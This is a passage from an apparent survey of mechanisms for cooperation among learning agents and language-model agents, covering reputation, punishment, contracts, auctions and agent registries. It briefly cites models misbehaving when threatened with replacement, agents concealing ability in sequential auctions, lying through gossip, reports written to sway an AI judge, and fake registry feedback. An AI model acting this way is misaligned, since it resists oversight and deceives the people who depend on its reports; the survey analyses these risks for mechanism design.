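Learners have no reason to protect a reputation until they agree on what it means. Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues (2021) found that Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma often failed to reach this agreement. If nobody treats agents in good standing better, an agent gains nothing by earning good standing, so it defects. A population can therefore settle on ignoring reputations, even when another equilibrium would support cooperation.

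The researchers added some agents with a fixed, cooperative strategy, which gave learners an incentive to maintain a good standing. They also gave each agent an extra reward based on how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. In the running example, a cooperator would earn 2 against its copy and a defector 1, so a bonus with the same weight as the ordinary reward cancels the gain from defecting. Combining the two changes stabilised cooperation. But a designer can add such a bonus only to agents whose rewards she controls, and an owner who wanted an agent to make as much money as possible would remove it.

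Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports preliminary but more encouraging results. In simulations of 500 Q-learners with no extra rewards, a central authority assigned reputations by a fixed rule. The learners came to cooperate under the stern judging and simple standing rules, but not under image scoring. These results depended on how many agents learned to cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. Once enough did so, the others quickly followed.

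A calculation shows where such a tipping point comes from. Under stern judging, an agent falls into bad standing by helping a bad partner or refusing a good one. Suppose half of a large population discriminate and half always defect. Discriminators are always in good standing, while a third of the defectors are at any time, because their last partner was bad. A discriminator receives help worth 2 half the time and loses 1 by helping two-thirds of the time, for a net gain of 1/3. A defector receives help one time in six and loses nothing, so it also gains 1/3. Discriminators do better than defectors if they make up more than half of the population, and worse if they make up less. If help were worth five times what the helper loses instead of twice, the tipping point would be a fifth.

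Whether learners start below or above this point depends partly on chance, and the way they learn affects whether they reach it before defection takes over. Chiva Gil found that random variation in the updates helped, as did adjusting the size of updates to how often an agent had tried each action. Earlier failures may therefore be partly due to the learning algorithm as well as to reputation itself. The simulations assume an honest authority that sees every action, and Chiva Gil leaves dishonest reports to future work.

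### Learned ratings

Agents can also learn to rate one another. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025), 400 agents on a grid each played a social dilemma with their four neighbours. Each agent learned one policy for playing and another for rating its neighbours between 0 and 1. It adjusted its ratings according to how they affected its neighbours' behaviour and its own later rewards, much as Yang's agents adjusted their payments. It also lost some reward if its ratings differed from those of other agents.

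An agent's reputation, P, is a running average of its ratings, and it changes the reward that the agent learns from:

reward for learning = β · (game reward) + (1 − β) · P · (game reward).

Suppose β is 0.5, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and a defector gets 1.3 from a cooperator. With four cooperative neighbours, a defector with a reputation of 0 learns from a reward of 2.6 instead of 5.2. A cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 learns from 3.5 instead of 4, so cooperating now brings the larger reward.

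In a mild prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector got 1.1 and its victim −0.1, agents with this method always cooperated. In a harsher one, with payoffs of 1.3 and −0.3, they cooperated 98% of the time. Agents with no reputations never cooperated in either game. Ren and colleagues also tested agents that could see reputations but learned from unaltered game rewards. These agents cooperated 95% of the time in the mild game and never in the harsher one.

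This last comparison is the most informative for self-interested agents, because the full method builds a fine for bad ratings into every agent's reward, and an agent whose owner removed that fine would lose nothing in the game itself. The formula also has a loophole. When an agent's game reward is negative, as when all its neighbours exploit it, a worse reputation reduces the loss it learns from. Ren and colleagues' main experiments did not include agents that tried to manipulate the ratings, for example by giving rivals low scores or exchanging high ones with allies.

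Song (2026), in *Designing Incentives for Networked Multi-agent Systems*, describes COOPER, a method in which agents learn to form reputations from gossip and their own dealings, without an extra reward for good standing. The agents cooperate in various networks and adapt to others that already follow different norms. But the method assumes that gossip is true, and Song lists strategic misinformation as an open question.

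### Punishment by other learners

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, combined several of these mechanisms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of the five agents in a population had separate neural networks for choosing a partner, playing the game and deciding whether to punish. Direct punishment let agents punish their own partners, while third-party punishment had them decide whether to punish players in games they had not played in. In some versions, agents could also choose partners by reputation.

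Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and its target's by 3. An agent that punished a defector also received a bounty. When the bounty was 7, the punisher lost 3 overall, and no population learned to punish or to cooperate. Agents could improve their reputations by punishing defectors, but this did not overcome the second-order free rider problem. When the bounty was 12, the punisher gained 2 overall, and cooperation spread under every scheme. Reputation without punishment or partner choice also failed to produce cooperation.

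With the larger bounty, the schemes had different strengths.

| Who could punish | Final cooperation | Punishment of cooperators | Final total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partners** | Lowest | Almost none | Highest |
| **Third parties** | Higher | Some | Lower |
| **Both** | Highest | Some | Lowest |

Agents under direct punishment punished cooperators and defectors alike for about the first 140 rounds of training (ten games each). Because many agents were still defecting, they had plenty of chances to learn that punishment was worthwhile only against defectors. Third-party punishment produced cooperation sooner, but it left too few defectors for every agent to learn this, so some kept punishing cooperators. A designer who looked only at the cooperation rate would allow both kinds of punishment, which left the agents with the lowest total reward.

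When agents could also choose partners, they learned to prefer cooperators. This raised cooperation under direct punishment but slightly slowed learning under the other two schemes. Populations of up to 30 agents behaved similarly.

A bounty can tempt agents to stage offences, with one agent defecting so that an accomplice can punish it. Under the bounty of 12 that Dasgupta and Musolesi chose, the accomplice gains 2 and the defector loses 3, so the pair loses 1, apart from whatever the defection itself earns. A bounty above 13 would make staged offences profitable, while one below 10 would leave nobody willing to punish. The money for the bounty has to come from outside the population.

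The reputation score is easier to exploit. An agent gains 1 point for cooperating, loses 1 for defecting and gains 2 for punishing a defector. An agent that defects and punishes another defector in every game therefore gains 1 point each time, as much as a cooperator that never punishes. Points also never expire, so an agent with a long good record can defect many times before its score falls below a newcomer's. Cooperation survived even though the agents were free to discover such tricks, which is some evidence of robustness. But Dasgupta and Musolesi assumed that reputations were complete and honest, and that the environment always correctly classified punishment as just or unjust.

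### Learning what to punish

Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022) found that a pointless rule can help agents learn to enforce useful ones. Their agents collected berries, some of them harmful, and could punish others for eating forbidden kinds. When the researchers also banned a harmless berry, agents got more practice at punishing offenders. They learned to enforce the rules sooner and punished fewer innocent agents. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that berries were plentiful in this setting, so it did not test whether punishment can overcome a conflict between individual and group interests.

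Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) gave agents no rules, but let every agent see all the punishments that others carried out. Each agent used these punishments to train a classifier that predicted whether the group would approve of an action. It received a small internal reward for punishing what its classifier marked as disapproved, and a small penalty for punishing anything else. When early punishments happened to agree, other agents learned to punish the same conduct, and shared norms emerged. In some simulations, these norms helped agents coordinate on one crop or share the work of cleaning a river.

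The built-in reward removes the second-order free rider problem only for agents given that reward. The method also teaches agents to follow whatever norm the group enforces, even a harmful one, as Boyd and Richerson's model of punishment predicts. The experiments tested whether useful norms would emerge among agents of the same design. They did not include a group that deliberately punished cooperators early on, when it would have had the most influence over what the other agents learned to punish.

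## Language-model agents under cooperation mechanisms, from 2024

A reinforcement learner learns the effect of a fine by paying it, often many times, whereas an agent built on a language model can read the rules and respond to a fine before it has ever paid one. The language-model agent also acts by writing, so its set of possible actions is open-ended, as Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Playing a game usually doesn't change the underlying model. The agent can adapt to what it has seen so far in a conversation, but over longer periods behaviour changes mainly because people switch to models that do better.

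In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) tested 14 early language models on multiple-choice questions about economic decisions. GPT-4 Turbo did best, but even it did no better than guessing when it had to find the best reply to another player's action. Mechanisms work by changing an agent's best reply, so if such a model fails to cooperate, the cause may be a failure to work out that reply rather than self-interest.

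Designers also face hidden information, because a model that supervises others can't see everything they have read or how they reached their answers. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) therefore argue that economists' theories of hidden types and hidden actions apply. They cite simulations in which models misbehaved when threatened with replacement, so a supervisor may not know an agent's payoffs either. Most experiments avoid this problem by telling each agent what to maximise.

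### The CoopEval tests

Tewolde and colleagues ran what they describe as the first comparison of different cooperation mechanisms on the same agents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning (working through a problem before answering). They instructed each model to earn as many points as possible for itself. They gave the actions neutral labels and left out the games' names so that the models couldn't simply recall a textbook answer.

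One game was the prisoner's dilemma from the running example. The other three were as follows.

- **Traveller's dilemma:** Two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns $2 more than the lower price and the other earns $2 less. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to $2.
- **Trust game:** One agent has already entrusted $1 to another and decides whether to entrust $4 more. The second agent turns each dollar into four and decides, at the same time, whether to share the proceeds equally. Both get $10 if they cooperate and $4 if they defect.
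- **Public goods game:** Three agents each decide whether to contribute 1 unit. The total grows by half and the agents share it equally, so a contributor gets back only 0.5 of its own unit.

In a single round, self-interested agents should defect in all four games. All the models except GPT-4o nearly always did, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

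The researchers then added the mechanisms. Under repetition, the same agents kept meeting, while under reputation, partners changed every round. In both cases, the continuation probability δ was 0.8 and agents saw the last three rounds. A simple form of reputation showed agents their partner's recent games. An extended form also showed the recent games of that partner's previous partners, and of those agents' partners in turn. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the agents voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

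Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation, given a high enough δ in the case of repetition and reputation. In each proof, the agents aim for an outcome they all prefer to a one-round equilibrium, and return to that equilibrium if anyone deviates. Bad equilibria remain even with contracts, because an agent gains nothing by being the only one to accept a contract.

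The proof for reputation uses a standing rule, so agents need the complete history. With the simple record, or with only three rounds of history, cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium, but it may depend on threats that agents would not want to carry out.

Those threats are large enough to outweigh the gain from defecting in all four games. The margin is smallest in the trust game, where an agent that keeps the proceeds gains 10 at once and loses 6 in each later round. Three rounds of punishment reduce its payoff by 6 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) = 11.7.

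### What each mechanism achieved

The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
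| **Simple reputation** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
| **Extended reputation** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column estimates what would happen if users kept switching to models that earned more. The researchers started with equal shares of each model and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those that did better against the current population. Without a mechanism, the few cooperators died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that failed to cooperate died out, and payoffs came close to the maximum. The researchers could not do the same calculation for reputation, because an agent's payoff there depends on a changing series of partners instead of a single match-up.

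The selection process included only six ready-made models, none of them built to exploit the others. An agent trained to do so might reveal weaknesses that the six did not, a possibility that Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work.

Contracts did better than mediation mainly in the public goods game. Under a well-designed contract, each agent does best to cooperate whatever the others do. A mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates can't help if one of the three agents stays out, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often stayed out. The gap between contracts and mediation closed once selection had reduced the numbers of these two models.

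The models were fairly good at designing contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of their proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case. The models did worse in the trust game, where the two agents have different roles and need different incentives. The agents voted on the proposals, so one good proposal was often enough.

Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. These averages are very uncertain, but they suggest that a model may accept terms that leave it worse off, so a designer can't assume that contracts are individually rational just because agents are free to refuse them.

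The ranking of mechanisms changed in a stag hunt, where an agent that expects others to cooperate has no incentive to defect. Average payoffs out of 5 were 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with simple reputation. Contracts did not help Qwen3-30B, perhaps because they made an easy game more complicated.

### Why reputation did worst

A simple record doesn't show whether a defection was justified. The extended record supplies some of that information, but cooperation was lower with it, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation.

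In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, models other than Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners in 50% to 100% of first rounds. Models then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, so early defections led to more. Cooperating did little to stop this or to earn an agent better treatment, since models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

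When the same two agents meet repeatedly, each sees how the other responds to its behaviour, but when partners change, agents also need to agree on how to judge conduct towards third parties. In Chiva Gil's simulations, a central authority helped the learners do this. In the CoopEval tests, each model had to interpret raw records for itself. The models mentioned uncertainty about the other agents in 58% of their explanations under reputation and did not mention reciprocity. An explicit rule for judging records might therefore help more than longer records, though Tewolde and colleagues haven't tested such a rule.

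In the prisoner's dilemma with extended reputation, the score was 0.36 when agents saw three rounds and δ was 0.8. It rose to 0.54 when agents saw only two rounds, and to 0.47 when δ was lowered to 0.7. The second increase is surprising, because a lower δ makes the future matter less and so should give agents less reason to cooperate. But the score also rose, to 0.41, when agents saw four rounds or when δ was 0.9, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

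The researchers ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times, so the averages across many combinations are more reliable than the result for any one combination. The test conditions also favored the mechanisms, because every prompt stated the payoffs, every record was accurate, and the software enforced every contract. Newer models have since replaced the six tested and may handle reputations better or find new ways to abuse them.

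### Sanctions and gossip among language models

Most people in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment came to choose the group that allowed sanctions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) gave language models a similar choice in a public goods game. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), contribution rates in that game were 69% to 94% for traditional models and 27% to 63% for models trained to reason, whose explicit reasoning led them to free ride.

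In the later CoopEval tests, models that answered without reasoning also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. However, their agents played a single round with no sanctions, so the two studies don't directly show that the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models has disappeared.

Being able to punish can make language models less cooperative. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible contributed less when costly punishment was available than in the same game without it. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most, with a correlation of −0.84, and the two models whose contributions stayed constant never punished. Falling contributions might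 have provoked some of the punishment, but punishment probably did some harm, given the lower contributions in those four models.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size it tested. Agents that contributed more received more punishment, which removed the incentive to contribute. People in some cities also punished cooperators, possibly out of revenge. Revenge doesn't seem to explain the models' behaviour, because the punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it punished others in the next.

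These results are a reason not to let language models punish one another at will. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose leaving enforcement to a fixed program. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability* describes the program as having one component that monitors a market for signs of collusion and another that raises penalties in steps. Agents don't have to give up any of their own payoff to punish others, so the second-order free-rider problem doesn't arise, but the designer must specify in advance what counts as an offence.

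Agents can also sanction one another through gossip. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had self-interested language models play a game in which they could give up some of their own payoff to help others and write short public messages about them. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), they found that gossip can sustain cooperation when each agent reads the others' messages before acting. A message can include a judgement as well as a record of what happened, which may spare the reader some of the interpretation that was difficult for models in the CoopEval tests. But an agent can also easily use a message to lie about a rival.

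Results for one model may not carry over to another. In one set of runs by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 54%, while six other models did so 2% of the time or less.

### Do truthful mechanisms stay truthful?

Agents from different companies can now communicate through shared protocols. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets them delegate tasks and negotiate, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools and data. Neither protocol does anything to make the resulting deals honest or efficient. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) therefore designed auctions and negotiations that could run over A2A and tested them with two of Meta's Llama models.

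In the second-price auction, three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The agent with the highest value won all 30 trials with each model. It bid exactly 90 every time when using Llama 4 Scout, but only once when using the smaller Llama 3.1, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

These errors cost nothing if the other agents bid honestly, because any bid above 65 would win at a price of 65. But if a rival bid 80, a bid of 75 would miss a profit of 10, and if a rival bid 95, a bid of 100 would win at a loss of 5. A designer who checked only that the right agent won would not notice the problem. On average, the bids were less than 1 below the true value, which looks more like imprecision than a strategy. The results show that replacing the model behind an agent can change whether it bids honestly, but two models from one family are too few to establish how common such errors are.

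Albayaydh and Zhao also had two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. An even split is worth 300 in total, but giving each agent all of the good it prefers is worth 400. When the agents reached a deal, it was worth 75% to 84% of the maximum on average, which means many agents did little better than an even split. Requiring a fixed message format ensured that the agents always reached a deal. Checking each message against the rules made outcomes more consistent but barely changed their average value with the larger model.

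Presenting the same choice more simply may help, as it did for people in Li's experiment. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) applies the idea to four families of language models. It tests them in a second-price auction and in deferred acceptance, a procedure that matches students to schools. Each student applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest. Rejected students then apply to their next choices, and the process repeats until nobody is rejected. Students do best to rank schools honestly, but may not realise it. The paper reports that simple interfaces steer the models, so a designer can influence their bids and rankings without changing the models.

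An agent that understands a single auction may still have reason to lie in a series of them. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) studies agents that buy a partly finished task, work on it and sell it to the next agent. If the best available agents are identical and each can resell the task for 10 after spending 3 on it, competition leads them to bid 7. The previous agent therefore receives the full value that its work creates for the next stage. The underlying theory, by Chang and colleagues (2020), assumes that each agent considers only its profit from the current sale. An agent that planned ahead might conceal its ability to avoid worse terms in later auctions, which is known as the ratchet effect.

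An agent whose preferences depend on its prompt may also have no stable value to report. According to a theorem in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts makes honesty worse than lying for such agents under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule. For example, an agent might value a fast delivery at 10 when its prompt stresses speed and at 6 when it stresses cost. If the agent reports 10 and pays 8, the purchase is worthwhile under the first prompt but not the second. The theorem does not show that such prompts are common, and an owner can avoid the problem by giving the agent one consistent objective.

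### Paying for advice written in words

Many language-model agents will be paid for advice that can't be expressed as a simple bid or rating. A company might ask several agents which supplier to hire, then use another model to choose a supplier and judge how good each agent's advice was. An agent could then earn more by writing a report that influences the model's judgment.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes separating these two uses of a report. All the advice may affect the company's decision, but each adviser's grade must depend on evidence that its own report did not influence, such as a later audit or other advisers' reports. In practice, some influence may remain. Della Penna proves that honest advice is still best if

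γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is how much more the adviser expects to earn from honest advice than from any alternative when it can't influence its grade. D is its outside interest in the decision, L is the most its payment can vary with its grade, and ε is the most its report can shift the grade probabilities.

Suppose honesty earns the adviser an extra 10, its outside interest is worth 4, and its payment can vary by 20. If ε is 0.1, the right-hand side is 8, so honesty is best. If ε is 0.2, the right-hand side is 12, and the condition fails. Tripling all the payments restores it, because 30 exceeds 4 + 24. But once ε reaches 0.25, the judge is too easy to influence for larger payments to help, because they increase the reward for influencing the grade at least as fast as the reward for honesty.

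A designer can use random audits to reduce how much a report influences its own grade, or build the system to limit how much any single report can affect the judge. Della Penna offers theorems and a design but leaves measurement in working systems for later.

### Registries and markets for AI agents

Agents that trade with strangers need some way to identify them and learn how they have behaved. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. *AgentValve* (2026) describes the standard's three registries, which record identities, collect feedback, and let agents request independent checks of their work. The ERC-8004 contracts have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026.

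*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied how agents use these registries and concluded that the resulting reputations are not a reliable basis for trust. The standard records identities and feedback but leaves others to decide what a rating means, what evidence it needs, how to combine ratings and how to handle false identities. Many registered identities are placeholders, and much of the feedback is coordinated.

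*AgentValve* cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues on three blockchains, where more than 98% of feedback records had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Removing feedback from suspect reviewers left 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum with no feedback, compared with 77.9% on BNB Chain and 86.8% on Base.

Fake feedback is also very cheap. The median transaction fee for a record was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.42 cents on BNB Chain, so a thousand fake ratings would cost about $55 or $4.20. One profitable fraud could cover that. Requiring proof of payment would help only a little, because an agent that pays itself through a second account loses only the fees.

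*AgentValve* proposes using a network of trust to decide which payments to authorise. As in earlier defences against Sybil attacks, false identities that vouch for one another can't increase the total amount that honest agents extend to the group. The scheme probably has the same drawback for honest newcomers as those defences.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, covers the whole process of buying and selling. Agents acting for consumers search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay, while other agents act for the businesses. Researchers supply artificial customers and businesses, then measure how much value the agents create and how vulnerable they are to manipulation and bias. This is a harder test than a game whose prompt states every payoff, because a consumer's agent has to learn what is on offer partly from agents trying to sell to it.
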